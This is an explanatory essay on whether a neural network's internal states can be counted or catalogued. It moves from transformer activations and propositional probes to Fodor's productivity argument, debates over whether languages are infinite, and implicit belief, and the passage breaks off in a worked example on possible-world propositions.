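# Can the representable internal states of a neural network be counted or catalogued?

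## What there is to count inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside them stand for. When such a model receives the sentence "Greg lives in Italy", it can then answer a question about where Greg lives, so something inside it must carry that information. The same model could have received "Greg lives in Peru", "Laura lives in Italy" or a sentence that nobody has written before. How many different pieces of information could it represent, and could anyone list them?

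The answer depends on what one decides to count, and that in turn depends on what a model does with a sentence.

### From words to vectors

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Greg lives in Italy." makes five tokens, including the full stop. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). At first, an embedding carries information about its own token alone, so the one for "Italy" holds nothing about Greg.

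The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, lets each token's vector take in information from that token and earlier ones, but not from later ones. For example, the vector at "Italy" can come to reflect that "Greg lives in" came before it. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

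The weights are the numbers that determine what attention and the MLPs do. During training, the model predicts the next token in large amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the vectors that flow through the network change from sentence to sentence.

A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes, people speak of a "residual stream". Later work takes this description from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer does the following:

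vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of attention + output of the MLP

The MLP works on the sum after attention has changed it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything earlier components have added. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares this residual stream to a wide radio band in which each component sends and receives on its own frequencies. A single vector can therefore carry many items at once, added together.

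An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied Tulu-2-13B, a mid-sized model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each vector. The model therefore has 40 × 5,120 = 204,800 of these numbers per token, and 1,024,000 for the five tokens about Greg.

### Four counts for one sentence

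Feng and colleagues also built a small closed world in which the counting is easy. It has 60 first names (including "Gregory"), 16 countries (including "Italy"), 41 foods and 14 occupations. Its only facts are that a person lives in a country, likes a food or has an occupation.

**Bit patterns.** Literally, an internal state is the full set of values of the network's activations at one moment. If the computer stores each value in 16 bits, the activations for the Greg sentence take up 16 × 1,024,000 = 16,384,000 bits. These bits allow at most 2^16,384,000 patterns, a number with nearly five million digits. With fixed weights, a given sentence produces only one pattern, and most patterns may never occur for any sentence. The count is also a poor measure of what the model can represent. Changing the last bit of a single activation creates a new internal state, but the model will very probably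 still answer "Italy".

**Features.** A feature is a property of the input or context that the network encodes. Researchers assume that it is usually encoded as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Feng and colleagues estimated a direction for each of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, or 131 directions in total. For Italy, for instance, they averaged the activation vectors that went with "Italy" and subtracted the average over all countries. To read a country from a new vector, they multiplied the vector by each country's direction, entry by entry, and added up the products. They chose the country with the highest total, or "no country here" if every total fell below a threshold. The Greg sentence uses two of the 131 directions. These cover only the features the researchers looked for. The model surely has many more, and a vector may encode more features than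 it has entries, which is called superposition.

**Propositions represented now.** A proposition is what a declarative sentence says, and it can be true or false. "Greg" alone is neither. In the closed world, each of the 60 names can combine with any of 71 attributes (16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations), which makes 60 × 71 = 4,260 propositions, 960 of them about where someone lives. The Greg sentence expresses one. Each passage in the experiment described two people with no value shared between them, and so expressed six propositions, three about each person. There are 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs of names, and each pair can be assigned countries in 16 × 15 ways, foods in 41 × 40 ways and occupations in 14 × 13 ways. The 131 names and attributes can therefore produce about 127 billion different descriptions.

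**Implicit beliefs.** Someone who believes that Greg lives in Italy will also agree, if asked, that he lives in Europe and that he does not live in Peru. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q*, for every *q*. For example, it would believe that Greg lives in Italy or the moon is made of cheese. A system with one belief would then have infinitely many. Most of them would be implicit, meaning that they have no stored representation of their own, and it is disputed whether they should be counted.

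Even the number of propositions depends on how a proposition is defined. Chalmers describes a standard view on which a proposition is a structure made of concepts, and he mentions a rival on which it is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The standard view counts "Greg lives in Italy" and "Greg lives in Italy or 2 + 2 = 5" as two propositions because their structures differ, while the rival counts them as one because they are true in exactly the same worlds. Much of the *p or q* list still counts as distinct propositions on the rival view, since adding "or it is Tuesday" does change the set of worlds.

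### When a pattern is a representation

A bit pattern exists whether or not it means anything, but features, propositions and beliefs can be counted only if something in the network stands for something else. Chalmers finds two ideas behind most philosophical theories of when one thing stands for another.

On one account, a state represents X if it carries information about X, meaning that it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. Neurons that fire at edges of a certain slant therefore represent those edges. Theorists disagree about how strong the correlation must be. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a state carries the information that *p* only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of *p* is 1. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of *p*. Suppose a pattern nearly always appears when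 Greg lives in Italy and occasionally when he lives in Peru. The pattern fails Dretske's test for carrying the information that Greg lives in Italy, but it passes the looser one. A network can therefore have more representations under the looser standard.

The other idea defines representation by use, so that a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour that concern X. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing the output. Feng and colleagues describe an example from earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt. In a passage about two people in two countries, changing the activations at the names was enough to make the model respond as if each person lived in the other's country.

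Both tests came out positive for a model trained on the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, then tested for information by training probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the activations so that a black tile became a white one. Chalmers reports that the model's moves then suited the altered board better than the real one.

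Chalmers thinks that neither information nor use is enough on its own. Information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often doesn't determine what a state represents. Interpretability researchers have in effect adopted both. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects its expression. They warn that the number of features can differ from the number of concepts. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may encode refusal in other structures too.

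### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough to know which propositions it represents. Chalmers separates conceptual interpretability, which identifies concepts such as *Italy* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositional interpretability, which identifies whole propositions and the system's stance towards them. For example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* can both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". In the closed world, "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru" and "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy" activate the same four features. Something else has to mark which name goes with which country, and researchers call this binding.

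Philosophers call the stance a propositional attitude. One can believe that Greg lives in Italy, want him to, or suppose for the sake of argument that he does. Three attitudes towards each of 4,260 propositions make 12,780 possible states, and attitudes that come in degrees, such as being 80% confident, add more. Whether a language model literally believes or wants anything is controversial. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that these models have internal representations, but inconclusive evidence that they have stable dispositions to act, which belief and desire also require. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using a broader category, generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. It can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have 70 as its target.

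Attitudes can also be occurrent or dispositional. An occurrent attitude is active now, as when someone is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. A dispositional attitude is usually inactive but ready to become active, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's activations encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights encode its dispositional ones.

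The suggestion fits what a model has learned in training. In one well-known experiment that Chalmers recounts, Meng and colleagues located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in a middle layer of a language model. Retraining that layer made the model place the tower in Rome and recommend flights to Rome to see it. (The edit was patchy: asked for a tower in Rome, the model did not come up with the Eiffel Tower.)

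Greg fits less neatly because he appeared only in the prompt, so the weights contain nothing about this particular Greg. The information about him is held in activations. While the model processes later sentences about something else, the vectors at "Greg" and "Italy" remain available, and attention can draw on them when a question about him arrives. Feng and colleagues describe a two-step process of this kind, in which the model retrieves the person's binding mark at around layer 15 and uses it to find the country at around layer 30.

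### Finite, unbounded, infinite

A network currently represents whatever its present activations stand for. It can represent anything that it would represent on some input with its weights unchanged. Given a passage about two people, the network currently represents six propositions. It can represent far more, and 4,260 is not an upper limit, because that figure depends on the experimenters' word lists. The lists don't include Norway, for example, but the model can presumably represent "Greg lives in Norway". A network may not be able to represent together everything that it can represent separately. When a passage described three people, Feng and colleagues' measure of binding no longer clearly distinguished the second person from the third. They suspect the measure was noisy, since their interventions still worked.

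A collection is finite if some whole number gives its size, and infinite otherwise, so even a collection with 2^16,384,000 members is finite. A process or length is unbounded if it has no set limit, although whatever it has reached so far is finite. In the series "Greg's neighbour lives in Italy", "Greg's neighbour's neighbour lives in Italy", and so on, every sentence has a finite number of words, but there is no longest sentence, so the series is infinite. Philosophers call the capacity to form indefinitely many thoughts in this way productivity. Whether any finite system has that capacity is a separate question from whether English has the sentences.

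### Counting, enumerating, cataloguing

Counting a collection means saying how many items it has, which can be the easiest of the three tasks. For example, we can multiply 60 by 71 without writing out any propositions.

A collection can be enumerated if some procedure reaches each item after a finite number of steps. This is possible for some infinite collections. For example, the series "Greg's neighbour", "Greg's neighbour's neighbour" and so on never ends, but adding one "neighbour" at a time eventually produces any phrase in it. If activations were exact real numbers, with endlessly many decimals, no procedure could reach them all. With 16-bit numbers, a procedure could list every activation pattern in binary order, given far more time than the universe has existed, but the list would not include what any pattern represents.

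A catalogue is a list that gives a meaning for each entry. The 131 labelled directions form a small catalogue, and with a reliable way to read the binding, they give a meaning for each of the 4,260 propositions without a separate entry for each. It helped that the researchers chose the labels before they looked. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. The entry for such a concept could include a direction and a measurable effect on the output but have no label.

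## The argument that a finite mind can think unboundedly many thoughts

In the closed world of Greg and Laura, 131 labels were enough to express 4,260 propositions, because the meaning of "Greg lives in Italy" depends on its parts and on how they combine. Philosophers call this compositionality. Combination in that world stopped after one step, since the result of joining a name with a country can't be joined with another country. English also has combinations that can be repeated, as in the series about Greg's neighbour's neighbour, where every phrase can become part of a longer one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought has the same feature. Their reasoning is called the productivity argument.

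### The argument in four steps

Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought* had already revived an old theory that people think in a mental language, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. Someone who believes that whales are mammals has a Mentalese sentence with that meaning, and it plays a certain role in her reasoning and decisions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor argued in 1975 that the only remotely plausible models of thinking were computational, and that computation needs a language-like medium. Neural networks weakened this argument because their computation doesn't require sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore based their argument on what thinkers can do.

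The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* illustrates the ability with the sentence "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter". In the next sentence Mary gives it to John's daughter's daughter, then to that woman's daughter, and so on. Each sentence names a different recipient and so expresses a different thought. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There is no longest thinkable thought. For any thought that a person can think, she can also think a longer one, so she can think infinitely many.
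2. The person is finite, so she cannot have a separate, unstructured symbol for each of these thoughts.
3. A finite thinker can have infinitely many thoughts only by building them from a finite stock of symbols, with rules that can apply to their own results. Such rules are called recursive.
4. Human thought therefore consists of structured representations built in this way.

The second premise is the least controversial, because a brain has no room for an endless supply of separate symbols. A system without that limit could have infinitely many representations without combining any. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a system of logic with an endless supply of sentence letters, each with its own meaning.

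This argument starts from the premise that a finite mind can think infinitely many thoughts and concludes that thoughts are composed of parts. Many linguists have also argued in the other direction, from recursive rules to an infinite language. Tiede and Stout (2010) point out in *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* that using both arguments together is circular, so the premise that there are infinitely many thoughts needs separate support.

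### Competence and performance

Taken literally, the first premise is false of everyone who has ever lived. A person who had a new thought every second for 100 years would have only about 3.2 billion thoughts, and she would lose track of John's descendants after a few steps.

Defenders of the premise reply by distinguishing competence from performance. Competence is the system of rules a person has mastered, and performance is what she does with it, given her limited memory, attention and time. Someone who has learned to add in columns knows a method that works for numbers of any length, although she would make mistakes with 500-digit numbers and could not finish some sums in her lifetime. We don't conclude that she has learned a method only for short numbers. On this view, a person who understands "John's daughter's daughter" has a rule that covers the whole series, and she fails at the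 fortieth step for reasons unrelated to the rule.

The obvious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that nobody has ever observed an infinite competence. It may be a convenient idealisation, like a frictionless surface, in which case there is no infinite ability for Mentalese to explain. Suppose one person's rule for "daughter" has no limit and another's stops at a thousand repetitions. Both get confused long before a thousand, so they behave identically.

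*Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach* (Huybregts, 2019) defends the distinction between knowing a language's rules and using them by pointing to errors. Speakers say things like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and this counts as an error only because they know a rule that it breaks. Some impairments also stop people from speaking while leaving their knowledge of the language intact. These are good reasons to separate rules from their use, but they don't show that the rules cover infinitely many cases. A chess player who absent-mindedly makes an illegal move also breaks a rule they know, and chess has a finite number of positions.

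Pencil and paper provide better evidence. A person can follow John's descendants much further with a written list than in her head, without learning anything new about daughters. This suggests that her ordinary limit comes from her memory, not the rule. It doesn't show that the rule would work at every length, because each test with more paper still reaches only a finite number of steps.

### Whether English has infinitely many sentences

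Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first premise with a claim about language. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, competent speakers can form and understand infinitely many sentences, and understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses. The premise about thought therefore depends on the claim that a language such as English has infinitely many sentences.

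Most linguists accept that claim, but Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in a 2010 chapter that nobody has shown it to be true. Pullum's *Applying Logic to the Study of Human Language Syntax* (2012) illustrates the usual argument with the phrases "very nice" and "very very nice", which are both grammatical. If adding another "very" always gives a grammatical phrase, there are infinitely many. But saying "always" assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Pullum compares this to arguing that people can live to any age because one year is a possible human age and adding a year to a possible age gives another possible age. We reject that argument because we know that adding a year eventually gives an impossible age. We have no independent evidence that adding "very" always gives a grammatical phrase, and long phrases might gradually become less grammatical.

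Even in mathematics, a long run of successes doesn't prove that a pattern always holds. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number. Pullum notes that the true count never exceeded the estimate in computations up to 10^14, although mathematicians have proved that it does for infinitely many larger numbers.

Real texts don't clearly show whether sentences can be infinitely many. Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, found a readable sentence of 334 words in a sample of 52,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, where the average is 18 words. He takes large collections of text to show that sentence length has no natural cut-off. But a missing cut-off is weak evidence for infinity, as *Semantics and the Number of English Sentences* (1979) argues, because the set of English sentences may have a blurred edge. Nobody is infinitely tall,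 even though there is no exact height at which a person starts to be tall. Some constructions also reach a limit early in practice. Pullum reports that Fred Karlsson searched for sentences with deeply nested clauses, such as "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped", and found hardly any.

Huybregts thinks that Pullum's side puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. He compares two tiny languages made only of the letter *a*. Two rules can generate *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on forever: write *a* and continue, or write *a* and stop. His grammar for only the first five strings has nine rules, and even just listing those strings takes five. A limit makes the grammar more complicated, so he treats infinity as the default and asks for an explanation of any limit.

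This is a good reason to write grammars without limits, but a weaker reason to believe that people can produce everything such grammars generate. Pullum suspects that linguists have mistaken a property of their tools for a property of language. He prefers grammars that state conditions on individual sentences, for example that an adverb comes before the adjective it modifies. Pullum and Scholz, quoted in Nefdt's *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics* (2024), observe that such conditions hold equally well whether a language has a few sentences, a huge finite number or infinitely many. Recursion doesn't always make a grammar simpler, either. Kornai points out that a recursive rule for adjectives correctly gives "big white dog", but the same kind of rule for words like "every" and "some" gives "every some dog", which a further rule would have to exclude.

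Both sides accept that a grammar can have a recursive rule and still produce only finitely many sentences. Pullum and Scholz constructed a grammar whose recursive rule can apply only once, given the words available. Huybregts gives his own example, which yields only "emerge behind curtains" and "emerge from behind curtains". He concludes that infinity is a property of the procedure, whose output may be finite for unrelated reasons. Nefdt thinks this answers the counterexample. It may do so for a theory of grammar, but it doesn't support the first premise, because the thoughts a person can think are the procedure's output.

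Langendoen (2010), in *Just how big are natural languages?*, agrees with Pullum and Scholz that whether natural languages are infinite is an open question. He and Paul Postal had made a similar criticism in 1984, before arguing that languages are even larger than their colleagues supposed. Speakers' judgements establish that a finite set of sentences belongs to English, a recursive grammar projects an infinite set from it, and English lies somewhere between the two. Unlike Pullum, Langendoen thinks the question matters, and he proposes to settle it by asking which sentences speakers need. A community that needs to refer to ever more distant ancestors has an infinite language, while one with more modest needs may have a finite one. However, he concedes that a large finite set would be enough for anyone with finite time and resources. He gets an infinite need only by setting those limits aside,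 which is the idealisation that critics of competence had questioned.

Kornai accepts that English is infinite but doubts that much depends on it. He imagines a speaker who tosses a fair coin before each word. Heads adds "great-" and tails ends the sentence with "grandfather was a true pioneer". The speaker can produce infinitely many sentences, each about a different ancestor, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. On average, these sentences carry 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2 bits. A report of a fair die roll has only six possible messages but carries 2.585 bits. Cutting off the language at around nine "greats" lowers its average by only about 0.02 bits. An infinite repertoire therefore doesn't mean that a speaker conveys, or a thinker holds, more information at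 any one time.

Infinitely many sentences may also express only finitely many propositions. Langendoen considers a language with *k* simple sentences and the words "not", "and" and "or". If the simple sentences are "Greg lives in Italy" and "Laura lives in Peru", there are four possible situations, since each sentence can be true or false. Any compound of the two is either true or false in each situation, which allows 2^4 = 16 patterns. Repeatedly adding "and Greg lives in Italy" never produces a seventeenth. With *k* independent sentences, the number of patterns is 2^(2^k), which is very large even for small *k* but always finite. On the view that a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, recursion with these three words therefore gives only finitely many propositions. The series about John's daughters gives infinitely many, because every step introduces another person.

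Nefdt concludes that Pullum's criticism obliges those who believe languages are infinite to give better reasons, but does not show that languages are finite. The first premise is in the same position. It is plausible if "can think" means that the thinker's rules set no limit, but no evidence supports it if the phrase means that she would succeed.

### A table in place of combination

Suppose that the range of human thought is finite but very large. Does a thinker still need composition?

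In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation without working anything out. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits within, say, an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that matches the present one so far and gives the next line. Block wanted to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, but his machine also shows that the third premise depends on the first. Such a table could cover any finite range of thoughts with a single unstructured entry for each, so it would need no part that stands for Greg in all the thoughts about Greg. A finite table cannot cover an infinite range, which is why an infinite range of thoughts seemed to require composition. If the range is finite, the main objection to the table is the resources it would require.

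We can work out the cost for a small language with 1,000 names and 100 relations between two people, such as "loves" or "sees". A simple sentence consists of a name, a relation and a name:

1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000,000 = 10^8 simple sentences

This includes sentences like "John loves John". If we join two simple sentences with "and", each of the 10^8 can go with each of the 10^8:

10^8 × 10^8 = 10^16 joined sentences

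If we ignore the order of the two halves and leave out repetitions, about 5 × 10^15 remain. A composing system covers all of them with 1,000 + 100 + 1 = 1,101 symbols and two rules for combining them, one for simple sentences and one for "and".

A 54-bit label is enough to give every joined sentence its own number, since 2^54 is about 1.8 × 10^16. The table is large because each number needs a separate entry to connect it with a meaning. At one entry per second, filling the table would take about 317 million years, while listing 1,101 symbols would take 18 minutes. If we allow ten simple sentences joined by nine "ands", which makes only 39 words, the composing system still needs 1,101 symbols, but the table needs (10^8)^10 = 10^80 entries, close to the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

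The table could be limited to the sentences that a person will actually meet, at most a few billion in a lifetime, only if someone knew in advance which ones these would be. Pullum mentions the card game bridge as a case of creativity that requires no infinity. There are about 5 × 10^28 ways to deal the cards to four players, so a player constantly faces deals she has never seen, and she copes because she understands cards and suits. Similarly, our ability to understand new sentences is evidence for composition and against a stored list, even if the number of possible sentences is finite.

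### John loves Mary, Mary loves John

Fodor and Pylyshyn had a second argument, which doesn't involve infinity. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this systematicity. A person who can think both thoughts may be unable to think that whales are mammals, so the connection holds between particular thoughts and doesn't come from general intelligence.

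Composition explains why a thinker who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the first thought consists of representations of John, loving and Mary in a certain arrangement, then a thinker who has it already has everything needed for the second. A table of thoughts gives no reason to expect this connection, because we could delete the entry for "Mary loves John" and leave "John loves Mary" in place. A table might still happen to contain both entries, so the argument is an inference to the best explanation, and it supports composition because composition predicts the connection.

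The two systems also differ in what happens when a thinker loses or learns a name. If someone with 1,000 names and 100 relations loses the name "Mary", she can still form 999 × 100 × 999 = 99,800,100 simple sentences, so she has lost 199,900 at once, all of them about Mary. If she instead learns a 1,001st name, she gains 1,001 × 100 × 1,001 − 100,000,000 = 200,100 sentences at once, whereas with a table she would have to learn each one separately. These predictions are about finitely many short sentences, so we can compare them with what people do without assuming anything about what they would do with unlimited memory.

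Inference shows a similar pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ability to draw one inference brings the ability to draw others of the same form. Anyone who can conclude from "Greg is asleep and Laura is out" that Greg is asleep can also conclude from "John is tall and Mary is rich" that John is tall. We would expect this if a single operation detaches one half of any thought with an "and" in it, whatever the halves are about.

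It is less clear that systematicity shows thoughts to be like sentences. A map with the labels "John" and "Mary" can place John north of Mary, and swapping the labels places Mary north of John. Maps have meaningful parts in meaningful arrangements, so they too are systematic. But they are poor at expressing logic. No ordinary map can show merely that John is not north of Mary, or that if he is away then she is at home, and people have such thoughts all the time. Many cognitive scientists accept that the mind uses several formats, some like sentences and others like maps or pictures. Systematicity alone is evidence only that thoughts have parts a thinker can rearrange. Finding out whether artificial networks have such parts requires experiments on the networks.

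### An infinite set of types

Composition alone doesn't make a language infinite. The small language with 1,101 symbols is fully compositional, but it has exactly 10^8 + 10^16 sentences if "and" can occur at most once in each. An infinite set of thoughts requires a rule that can apply to its own results any number of times and keep producing new meanings.

If a thinker has such a rule, then for every whole number *n* the rule gives a thought about the person *n* steps down the line of John's daughters. No two of these thoughts are the same, so there are as many thoughts as whole numbers. Pullum's charge of circularity applies to the claim that people have a rule without a limit, not to this proof, which concerns only what the rule defines.

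The proof counts types. A type is a repeatable pattern, such as the thought that John's daughter is asleep, and a token is one occurrence of it in one thinker at one time. A person can have many tokens of one type, but she will never have any of most types. Even if our tireless thinker never repeated herself, her 3.2 billion thoughts would cover only about one in three million of the 10^16 joined sentences. Every type in the infinite set is finite in length. Langendoen and Postal also allowed infinitely long sentences, which would make the set too large to enumerate, but no finite thinker could finish such a sentence.

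The thinker's actual memory also does not allow her to have a token of each type, even one at a time. With 1,101 symbols, there are 1,101^*L* strings of *L* symbols, most of them gibberish. For strings of 39 symbols, that is fewer than 10^119. If *L* has any upper limit, the total is finite. A more compact notation, such as "John's descendant after 40 daughters", only postpones the problem, since the numbers need more and more digits. To get through the whole series, a thinker would need a memory that could always grow, but a fixed brain or network has a finite number of states. If its premises hold, the productivity argument therefore shows that a finite set of symbols and rules can define an unbounded set of representable types, but not that any thinker does or could occupy infinitely many states.

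## How many beliefs a finite believer has

The productivity argument is about thoughts that a person could think, and a finite mind never has to hold all of those at once. But a person does have all her beliefs at once. Someone who believes that Greg lives in Italy goes on believing it while she sleeps or plans her lunch. If she has infinitely many beliefs, her present, finite state must somehow account for every one.

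### Fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who knows that there are eight planets and also seems to believe that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, fewer than 11, and so on for every larger number. She would agree with each of these claims if asked. The claims are different, since finding a ninth planet would disprove "fewer than 9" but not "fewer than 10".

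Chalmers's case of *p or q*, which he qualifies with "arguably", produces infinitely many beliefs without using numbers. The planets are a better example because almost everyone readily accepts that there are "fewer than 10". Many people who believe that Greg lives in Italy would find "Greg lives in Italy or the moon is made of cheese" odd, and would need a little logic to see that it must be true.

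Both cases are awkward for representationalism, the view that believing something normally means having a representation of it in the mind. In Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence of Mentalese. Philosophers say the sentence is in the person's "belief box", which only means that she is ready to use it as a belief, for example in reasoning and planning. If each belief needs its own sentence in the box, then someone who knows the number of planets needs infinitely many sentences, which no brain can store.

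Composition lets a thinker with 1,101 symbols form any of 10^16 joined sentences when she needs one. But if she has to store the sentences she accepts, each takes up its own space, so composition doesn't solve this problem.

The problem remains even if we leave out the infinite series of numbers. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines a woman, Cynthia, who knows that there is beer in her fridge. She could describe it by location, brand, price, number of bottles and so on. For each variable, she would accept many values. The number of bottles, for example, could be "at least three", "about four" or "fewer than 100". If we suppose, for illustration, that there are nine variables with ten acceptable values each, they combine into a billion beliefs. Storing even 1% of them would take 10 million sentences about the beer.

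### Stored beliefs and beliefs that follow from them

Representationalists usually reply that most beliefs have no stored sentence of their own. A person believes something explicitly if she has a stored representation with that content, and implicitly (or tacitly) if she believes it without one. This distinction comes from a discussion that includes Dennett's *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986). On the usual account, an implicit belief is one that the person could quickly derive from her explicit beliefs. For example, someone who has stored "There are eight planets" can derive "There are fewer than 10" if the question comes up. She can also combine several beliefs. If Cynthia knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer, and that the door is part of the fridge, she can derive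 that there is cheap beer in the fridge.

The distinction between explicit and implicit beliefs differs from the one between occurrent and dispositional beliefs. A sleeping person's belief about the capital of France is inactive, but it may well be explicit, because she learned it at school and stored it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of a belief that is neither active nor stored. Before reading this sentence, you had probably never considered whether Ronald McDonald was once president of the United States, but you would have denied it at once if asked.

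A stored sentence seems to count as a belief only if the person also accepts some of its obvious consequences, so having explicit beliefs seems to require having implicit ones. In Big Think's *Daniel Dennett*, Dennett imagines a surgeon inserting a single belief into a patient's brain. He uses the case to argue that beliefs belong to larger systems of ideas and that a brain couldn't store them like a library of sentences. Suppose the surgeon inserts "There are twelve planets". If the patient still names eight planets when asked for the full list, and denies that there are more than ten, we would hardly say that he believes there are twelve.

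With this distinction, a person can have finitely many stored sentences but infinitely many beliefs. There can also be more stored sentences than beliefs they express. The Open Encyclopedia describes theories on which people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, and several fragments may hold copies of the same belief. Someone with three copies of "Greg lives in Italy" has three stored representations but only one belief about where Greg lives.

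### How quick is quick?

There may be a sharp line between explicit and implicit beliefs, since a sentence is either in storage or not. But how quickly a person can derive something is a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates what she implicitly believes from what she could work out but doesn't yet believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this point to Field and Lycan. Someone who knows that there are eight planets can see at once that there are fewer than 10. She needs a moment to see that the number is a power of two, and longer to work out that there are 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs of planets. It is unclear whether she already believed that there are 28 pairs.

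How many implicit beliefs a person has depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose that she reads five digits per second, and that she implicitly believes "There are fewer than *N* planets" only if she can read *N* and agree within ten seconds. She can then read numbers of up to 50 digits, so she has about 10^50 of these beliefs. If we allow her eleven seconds, she can read 55 digits and has about 10^55, or 100,000 times as many. The total is finite under any fixed time limit but infinite without one, and nothing about the person determines which limit we should use.

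Speed may also be the wrong test. Schwitzgebel points out that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Before doing the sum, though, most people don't seem to have a belief about 112 and 3, only a disposition to form one. We say that a person believed the answer about the planets all along but has only just found out the one about 112, although both answers may take her about a second.

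He adds that people with conflicting beliefs would believe everything. Suppose someone has stored "Greg lives in Italy" and, from an older conversation, "Greg does not live in Italy". By Chalmers's step, the first gives her "Greg lives in Italy or the moon is made of cheese". The second rules out the first half of that sentence, leaving "the moon is made of cheese". She could reach any other conclusion by the same two easy steps.

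A representationalist can reasonably answer that the derivation has to be one that this person would actually make. People who notice a contradiction wonder which half is wrong, and they don't draw unrelated conclusions about the moon. But this answer changes the test. What the person implicitly believes now depends on how she is inclined to reason as well as on what follows from her stored sentences, and such inclinations also vary in strength.

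Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a real difference between stored and derived beliefs. Cynthia might have stored "There is beer in the fridge" or "There is Lucky Lager in the fridge", or both, or neither, and he sees no realistic way to find out. We could time her answers, but the times would also depend on how long she takes to process the words. This shows that it would be hard to discover which beliefs are explicit, not that there is nothing to discover. Even someone who knew exactly what Cynthia had stored might not know where her implicit beliefs end.

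### The chess program and its queen

Some apparent beliefs are neither stored nor derivable from anything stored. Dennett described a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early. Its programmers never wrote a rule about doing this, and no such rule follows from the many specific strategies they did write. The habit results from how the program's parts work together.

Few philosophers would say that the program literally believes it should get its queen out early, but a person could have a similar habit. Suppose Laura always sits near the door, chooses aisle seats and avoids lifts, but has never thought "I should be able to leave quickly". We might explain her behaviour by saying that she believes this. If we are right, a list of all her stored sentences and everything she could quickly derive from them would leave out one of her beliefs.

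A representationalist can account for such beliefs by accepting that Laura believes something whenever her behaviour fits the pattern of believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this risks giving up representationalism, because what she believes would then depend only on whether her behaviour fits the pattern, whatever she has stored.

### One state with 64 beliefs, or infinitely many

How many beliefs a person has depends on which propositions they believe and on when two beliefs count as different. The second question depends heavily on whether propositions are sets of possible worlds or structures like sentences. Robert Stalnaker applied the possible-worlds view to belief in 1984, and David Lewis took a similar approach.

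A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose there are only three facts to know: whether Greg lives in Italy, whether Laura lives in Peru and whether John is asleep. Each can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. A proposition is a set of these worlds, and each world is either in the set or not:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2^8 = 256 propositions

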